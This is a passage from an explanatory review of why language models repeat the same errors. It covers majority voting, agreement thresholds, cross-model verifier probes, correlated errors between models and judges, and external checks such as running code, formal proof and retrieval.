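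Ku repeated the experiment on 1,037 questions from ten older tests. The table gives error counts calculated from the published percentages. The first column counts errors in a separate run with one answer per question, and the second counts how many of those errors the model corrected when Ku shuffled the options.

| Model | Errors, single run | Of these, corrected after shuffling | Errors, first of five samples | Errors after voting |
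|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 12 | 2 | 28 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15 | 3 | 25 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 | 6 | 30 | 21 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24 | 11 | 30 | 23 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 29 | 15 | 29 | 17 |
| QwQ-32B | 71 | 32 | 57 | 53 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 382 | 129 | 374 | 323 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 449 | 158 | 428 | 388 |

Ku concludes that leading models' errors are deterministic and that voting cannot fix them. GPT-5 made 12 errors in the single run and only about two fewer with voting. The last two columns seem to contradict Ku, since voting corrected 18 of the 28 errors in GPT-5's first samples, but those samples were unusually poor compared with the single run, for reasons that are unclear.

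The shuffled run gives better support for Ku's conclusion. The three most accurate models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, together corrected 11 of their 49 errors (22%) when the answer options were shuffled. The two small models corrected 35% of theirs, and the other three models 47%. The correction rate therefore doesn't fall steadily as accuracy rises, and 49 errors is still a small number. These counts also don't show whether a model switched to a different wrong answer after shuffling.

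GPT-5's agreement with itself was a reliable sign of a correct answer on this test, despite some persistent errors. Its five samples matched on 92.8% of the questions, or about 962. Ten errors remained after voting, and even if all ten were unanimous, only about 1% of its unanimous answers would have been wrong. That is a very good result for such a simple check, although the check would do little to find those ten errors.

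#### GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5

*When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) tests two more recent models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on financial questions. It puts each question in several versions, for example by rewording it, reordering the options, adding irrelevant text or translating it. According to the summary of results in Bahuguna's *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026), the two models answered about nine questions in ten correctly, but 60% of their errors had a consistency score of at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. Of those errors, 77.7% were identical in every version.

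By calculation, about 47% of all the errors persisted through every change to the question. Changing the question is a stricter test than sampling repeatedly with one prompt, but the result suggests that rewording would still miss nearly half of these models' mistakes. The consistency score is based on entropy, so a score of 0.8 doesn't mean that 80% of the answers matched. The figures may not apply to newer models.

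### Shrinking gains from majority voting

Majority voting once improved accuracy a great deal. In an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), voting among 40 samples raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, an older Google model, from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K. Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, found much smaller gains with Google's Gemini 2.5 models. Voting among 20 samples raised Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's accuracy on HotpotQA by 0.4 percentage points, and voting among 15 raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on MATH-500 from 98% to 99.6%.

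Repeated sampling removed a larger share of errors from Gemini 2.5 Pro than from PaLM, the weaker model. Gemini's error rate fell by 80%, from 2% to 0.4%, while PaLM's fell by 41%, from 43.5% to 25.6%. Small absolute gains therefore don't show that a model's remaining errors are consistent across samples. Loo argues that repeated sampling is now mostly wasted on tasks a model already solves reliably, which is reasonable as a point about computation, because fifteen samples require about fifteen times as much.

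This comparison is loose, since the tests differ and Gemini 2.5 Pro's gain amounts to eight questions at most. Loo also had a second model pick the most consistent answer instead of counting votes, and that model may have detected mistakes in the reasoning. The gains shrink mainly because fewer errors are left to correct, as Althoubi also concluded.

#### When voting makes an answer worse

On hard questions, voting can reduce the chance of a right answer. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and the same wrong answer 50% of the time, a single sample is right 30% of the time, but a vote among many samples is almost never right. Bahuguna drew 64 samples for each GPQA Diamond question from Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. Voting lowered the expected accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3%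 to 31.3% for Llama, because a few questions improved by as much as 70 points.

These percentages sound worse than they are, because they largely reflect that both models are usually wrong on this test. Voting left Qwen with a wrong answer on about 63% of the questions, and its accuracy must have fallen on nearly all of those, except where it was never right before voting. The result does show that average accuracy can improve even when accuracy falls on most individual questions.

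Bahuguna also tried using agreement to decide how many samples to draw. The method drew eight samples, accepted the most common answer if at least 75% agreed, and otherwise voted with 64. It was almost exactly as accurate as always voting with 64, but used 63% as many samples for Qwen and 71% as many for Llama. A large gain in accuracy was unlikely, since both approaches return the most common answer. Agreement is still useful for saving computation. In Ding's data, stopping once the samples agreed would have cut the number of samples by 60% without increasing errors.

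Bahuguna found that high agreement was a poor guide to whether an answer was right. At 75% agreement or higher, Qwen was right on 52.5% of questions and Llama on 28.6%, slightly below Llama's accuracy at the lowest level of agreement. Llama reached 75% agreement on only 35 questions, and its accuracy was close to chance throughout, so this result is weak evidence about more capable models.

Token probabilities did not help to choose between Qwen's conflicting samples either. Qwen was typically just as confident in samples that disagreed with the most common answer, favoring the answer it gave over the nearest alternative by at least 780 million to one. This fits the earlier suggestion that the answer is determined before the model writes it down, in which case confidence-weighted voting would help little.

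A method that selects among sampled answers can succeed only if at least one of them is right. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) tested three open reasoning models on competition mathematics and found that the gains from better selection were limited because some problems had no right answer among the samples. Methods that produce new answers avoid this limit, but they can replace right answers with wrong ones.

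### Using agreement in practice

The error rate among answers that pass a threshold such as 80% agreement varies. On GPQA, it ranged from 28% to 50%, depending on the model and the prompt. Users should therefore set the threshold by testing on questions from their own task with known answers, using the same model version, prompt and sampling settings as in real use, and repeat the test whenever any of these changes.

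The number of labelled questions needed depends on the error rate the user can accept. If 59 randomly chosen answers pass the threshold and none is wrong, the user can be 95% confident that the error rate among such answers is below 5%. To be as confident that it is below 1%, the user needs 299 answers without an error. A single overall rate may also hide differences between kinds of question. *Score × Decoder* (2026) points out that a score that ranks the answers to each question correctly can still be a poor basis for abstaining if its values are not comparable across questions.

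High consistency is not a good reason to choose a model. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) measured whether ten leading models applied concepts the same way when writing an answer and when later evaluating it. The more consistent models were more vulnerable to mistakes in a clinical test, though this kind of consistency differs from agreement between samples.

Passing on questions with low agreement helps only if the recipient answers them more accurately. In Ding's simulation, sending such questions to a higher tier gave at most 36% accuracy, while using mini for every question gave 40%. GPT-4.1 was less accurate than mini on these questions. Before building such a system, it would help to count how many errors the second step corrects and how many it introduces.

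Samples should differ in more than the random seed. Rewording the question and shuffling the options can expose answers that depend on one prompt, like those of GPT-4.1 mini. The new wording should keep the question's meaning, and answers should be compared by their content, not their option letters. Results for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 suggest that these changes will probably catch fewer errors in stronger models.

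Even unanimous answers need another check when a mistake would be serious, particularly if every sample relies on the same document. *FinVeriQA* (2026) tested a system that answers financial questions from retrieved text. Corrupting the figures in that text reduced accuracy to zero, but average agreement was 0.59, against 0.55 with clean text, because all the samples relied on the same wrong figures. With all the evidence corrupted, 65% of answers were errors that a check against the same text failed to flag. A check against an independent source reduced this to 23%.

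## Can a second model catch the errors that the first repeats?

A second model can catch some of the errors that the first repeats, because different models often fail on different questions. How many it catches depends on its own accuracy and on how many errors it shares with the first. A second model helps least with the best models, which have no larger model to check them and seem to share many of their errors with each other.

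### The cross-model probe

Tan and colleagues designed a detector specifically for consistent errors. Their cross-model probe adds a second language model, the verifier, to an ordinary probe.

1. Record the first model's activations for the question and its answer. A probe trained on such activations turns them into an error score, *s<sub>M</sub>*.
2. Give the same question and answer to the verifier as text. The verifier only reads them and writes nothing.
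3. Record the verifier's activations. A separate probe, trained on the verifier's activations for answers already marked right or wrong, turns them into another error score, *s<sub>V</sub>*.
4. Take a weighted average of the two scores:

$$\text{score} = (1-\lambda)\,s_M + \lambda\,s_V$$

The weight *λ* lies between 0 and 1, and the researchers chose the value that worked best on a separate set of answers. Suppose the first model's probe gives a wrong answer a score of 0.2, which suggests the answer is correct, and the verifier's probe gives it 0.8. With *λ* at 0.85, the combined score is 0.71.

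The table shows AUROCs for Qwen2.5-7B's consistent errors on SciQ with four verifiers. Qwen2.5-7B's own probe scored 0.825.

| Verifier | *λ* | Verifier's probe alone | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.25 | 0.813 | 0.836 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.50 | 0.813 | 0.845 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.85 | 0.874 | 0.879 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.00 | 0.869 | 0.869 |

The small verifiers did slightly worse than Qwen2.5-7B's own probe, but combining the two scores worked better than using either alone. The small verifiers' activations therefore seem to contain some information that Qwen2.5-7B's probe missed. Combining scores added little with the large verifiers. Llama-3.1-70B's probe did almost as well alone, and with Qwen2.5-72B the best weighting gave Qwen2.5-7B's probe no weight. The larger gains mainly show that a 70-billion-parameter model is better at judging a 7-billion-parameter model's answers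 than the smaller model is. Nobody has a verifier ten times the size of the largest models, so the gains of 0.01 to 0.02 from the small verifiers are probably a better guide to the gains possible for those models.

Llama-3.1-70B also graded the answers used to train the probes, so its probe might have partly learned Llama's grading patterns. But Qwen2.5-72B did nearly as well without grading any answers, so learned grading patterns can't explain most of the gain.

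Tan and colleagues also tested the method on four models and both question sets, usually with Qwen2.5-14B as the verifier. The average AUROC on consistent errors rose from 0.81 to 0.86 with probes trained on the same question set, and from 0.75 to 0.83 with probes trained on the other set. The average on inconsistent errors rose from 0.91 to 0.94 with same-set probes and from 0.89 to 0.92 with other-set probes. Consistent errors remained harder to detect, but the gap narrowed.

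The method needs labelled answers and both models' activations, but companies that sell access to closed models generally don't provide activations. The results for the large verifiers suggest that a user could do without the closed model's activations by giving its answers to an open verifier and using only the verifier's probe. They would still need labelled answers to train the probe.

*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) describes a method that needs no labels and measures how improbable the first model's answer is according to a second model's token probabilities. Like the verifier in the cross-model probe, the second model reads the answer only once, whereas sampling methods generate several new ones. The paper does not claim that this always works better than sampling. One reason for caution is that Lee and colleagues found likelihood scores were close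 to chance at separating true from false answers taken from datasets.

### How many errors do two models share?

The cross-model probe depends on models rarely sharing consistent errors. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently repeated only 9.6% of Qwen2.5-14B's consistent errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) seem to contradict this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They compared more than 350 models and report that when both models in a pair were wrong, the two gave the same answer 60% of the time.

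The 60% comes from Helm, a Stanford leaderboard with results for 71 models on questions with four options. Two models that picked wrong options at random would agree a third of the time. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions have ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

The 9.6% and the 60% also have different denominators. Tan and colleagues counted all of one model's consistent errors, including those on questions the other model answers correctly. Kim and colleagues counted only the questions that both models got wrong. Suppose one model makes 100 consistent errors, and a second model answers 70 of those questions correctly. On the other 30, it gives the same wrong answer as the first model 18 times, and on 10 of those 18 it does so in every sample. The models agree on 60% of the questions that both got wrong, but the second consistently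 repeats only 10% of the first one's consistent errors.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) combines the two parts of this calculation in one measure, which is how often both models give the same wrong answer when at least one of them is wrong. Kim and colleagues report a similar figure in their appendix, about 24% on both leaderboards for two models of average accuracy from different companies.

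These figures make it possible to estimate what share of one model's errors another model repeats. Let *J* be the agreement when at least one model is wrong and *K* the agreement when both are. If the two models have the same error rate,

$$\text{share of errors repeated} = \frac{2J}{1 + J/K}$$

This gives about 34% on Helm and 30% on the Hugging Face leaderboard. Someone who checks a model's answers to multiple-choice questions against those of a similarly accurate model would therefore miss roughly a third of its errors. Tan and colleagues found a lower share, probably because their second model was larger, their questions weren't multiple-choice, and they counted an error as shared only if the second model repeated it every time.

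Some pairs of models agree on wrong answers far more often than average. On Helm, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra-X-v3 gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no public statement that the two are related, so a user could easily have chosen one to check the other.

### Does the overlap grow with capability?

Kim and colleagues conclude that more accurate models make more similar errors, even when they come from different companies. The table shows what their statistical model predicts for pairs at different levels of accuracy. "High" and "low" mean that both models are one standard deviation above or below average accuracy.

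| Accuracy of both models | Hugging Face, both wrong | Hugging Face, at least one wrong | Helm, both wrong | Helm, at least one wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 39% | 26% | 52% | 23% |
| Average | 40% | 24% | 60% | 24% |
| High | 45% | 26% | 74% | 32% |

On both leaderboards, when two models are both wrong, more accurate models give the same wrong answer more often. For catching errors, the total number of errors the models share matters more, and the evidence on that is mixed. On questions that at least one model gets wrong, agreement rises with accuracy on Helm, but on Hugging Face two weak models agree as often as two strong ones. The evidence that better models share more of their errors therefore comes mainly from Helm.

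Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a different measure. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy on two multiple-choice test sets and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Their measure, CAPA, compares how often two models agree (*c*<sub>obs</sub>) with how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would agree (*c*<sub>exp</sub>):

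$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

For example, suppose two models each answer 80% of a set of ten-option questions correctly. If they were unrelated, they would both be right 64% of the time and choose the same wrong option another 0.4% of the time. If they actually agree on 75% of the questions, CAPA is about 0.30. (The full version uses the probability each model gives to every option, not just its choice.)

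CAPA rose strongly with accuracy on both test sets, and the trend was stronger among instruction-tuned models. CAPA was only slightly higher on harder questions, so Goel and colleagues don't think difficulty explains much of the trend.

False reference answers, discussed earlier, might explain some of it. If two perfect models were tested with an answer key that is wrong on 2% of questions, each would score 98% and they would agree on every question. CAPA would be 1, its maximum, although neither model had made a mistake. The effect is much smaller for real models, but it grows with accuracy. It affects the results of Kim and colleagues in the same way.

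### Leading models from different companies

Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three of Anthropic's Claude models on 46 GPQA questions, using the most common answer among each model's samples. The chance rate accounts for how often each model chose each letter when it was wrong, so a shared preference for one letter doesn't count as a shared error.

| Compared with GPT-4.1 | Both wrong | Same wrong option | Share | Expected by chance |
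|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 | 67% | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 | 71% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 | 50% | 27% |

The overlap was clearly above chance for Haiku (*p* = 0.003) and Sonnet (*p* = 0.005) but not for Opus (*p* = 0.07). Agreement on the shared errors was also high, averaging 0.84 to 0.93 for GPT-4.1 and 0.70 to 0.87 for the Claude models. GPT-4.1 got about 24 questions wrong, so the Claude models repeated between a quarter and two fifths of its errors, close to the leaderboard estimate of a third. Ding calls the comparison exploratory because it used few questions, took only ten samples per question from each Claude model, and had no control over their temperature. The answer key may be wrong for at least one of the six questions that all four models missed, since every model chose D and the key lists B.

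Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested more recent models as judges that choose the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of 400 pairs from RewardBench, a test set for judges. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means that two judges always fail on the same pairs. Five small open-weight models, which anyone can download, were right 66% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was only 0.20.

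Two of the leading judges made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were unrelated. Each is wrong about 8% of the time, so one would repeat about 62% of the other's errors and catch the remaining 38%.

A second model must be accurate as well as different to be a useful check. An open-weight judge shares fewer errors with a leading judge (average correlation 0.07) and would catch about 55% of the leading judge's errors. But it would also disagree with about a third of the leading judge's correct choices, compared with about 3% for another leading judge. Only about one in eight of the open-weight judge's disagreements would therefore identify a real error, compared with half for the other leading judge.

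Wrong labels could produce much of the correlation between the leading judges' errors on RewardBench. If 5% of the labels were wrong and these judges' real errors were unrelated, their apparent errors would still have a correlation of about 0.56. The same labels would produce a correlation of only about 0.1 between leading and open-weight judges, close to the measured 0.07. Hossain and colleagues found that reversing up to 10% of the labels at random barely changed their results, but they used ten weaker judges, whose many real errors would largely hide the effect. On a second test set, which covers safety, the three leading judges' errors had a correlation of 0.60, and the judges were right 71% of the time. About a quarter of those labels would have to be wrong to explain the correlation, so it is more likely that the judges share errors, or share a view of safety that differs from the labellers'.

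#### Adding more models

Adding models would help steadily if their errors were unrelated, but *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that the errors of 15 leading models overlap. All 15 were wrong on 16 of 480 questions in one test and 6 of 200 in another, or about 3% each time. A standard statistical model based on the average correlation between pairs predicted only 0.1% and 0.5%. So even when pairs of models share few errors, every model in a pool can fail on the same questions. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, among the roughly 12,000 in MMLU-Pro, that all 37 of its models got wrong. On some of them, all 37 chose the same wrong option, which could mean either a shared mistake or a faulty answer key.

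*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The paper attributes this gap to shared errors, but the vote also counted weak models equally with the best one. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so on about 14% of them the vote missed a correct answer that some model had given.

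### Why do models make the same mistakes?

Models may share errors because they learned the same falsehoods from similar text. *Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether shared knowledge is the whole explanation. The researchers wrote 10,000 prompts that each contained 32 random characters and an instruction to choose A, B, C or D. These prompts have no right answer, and knowledge of the world doesn't help a model choose.

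Some pairs of models still agreed more often than chance, with a Cohen's kappa of up to 0.35. Kappa subtracts the agreement expected from how often each model picks each letter, so a shared preference for the letter A would not raise the score. The models must have responded to the particular characters in similar ways, for example by choosing a letter that appeared in the string. Models can therefore share habits unrelated to facts, but this result does not show how much those habits contribute to errors on real questions.

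The same researchers pooled 125 answers per question from five open models with 4 to 235 billion parameters. They tested five ways of combining the answers, including majority voting and weighting by stated confidence, on four sets of yes-or-no questions. None of the five consistently did better than a single answer. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the models gave the same wrong answer to 53% of the questions that more than one of them got wrong. These problems have many possible wrong answers, so chance explains little of this agreement.

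### Checks that don't depend on a model's opinion

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues argue that repeated sampling works well in mathematics and programming because an outside check can reject wrong answers there. The check's result doesn't depend on how often a model repeats an answer or how many other models agree with it. It can reject a repeated error but can't supply the right answer.

Running code can check an answer that is a program or that a program can test, for example by substituting a solution into an equation. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment, DebugBench, in which feedback from running code helped models fix syntax and reference errors but not logic errors. Code with a logic error often runs normally and returns the wrong result, so detecting the error requires knowing the right result. Unit tests provide the right result for the cases they cover. But if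 the same model writes both the code and the tests, one misreading of the task can make both wrong, and the tests will pass.

Formal proof is stricter but applies to fewer questions. A person or a model writes the claim and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program checks every step. The program rejects a false step however plausible it looks. This works for mathematics and for software with a precise specification, though translating the claim and proof can take a lot of work. The checker confirms only the formal statement, so a person still has to make sure it matches the original question.

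Neither of these checks applies to most of the errors that Tan and colleagues counted, which were short answers to questions about science and general knowledge. The main way to check those is retrieval, or finding a document that supports or contradicts the answer. This works only if a reliable source covers the question. Retrieval also usually relies on a language model to check whether the text supports the answer, which can reintroduce some of the errors it was meant to avoid. Even checking against an independent source missed some errors in the test of financial questions described earlier.

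A forecast can't be checked until the event happens. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues included 100 questions about events after the models' training data ended, and all five ways of combining answers did no better than guessing. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 on 568 questions. This probably overstates how similar the models are. If an error is the difference between the forecast and what happened, two models that always answered 50% would have perfectly correlated errors because they faced the same events.
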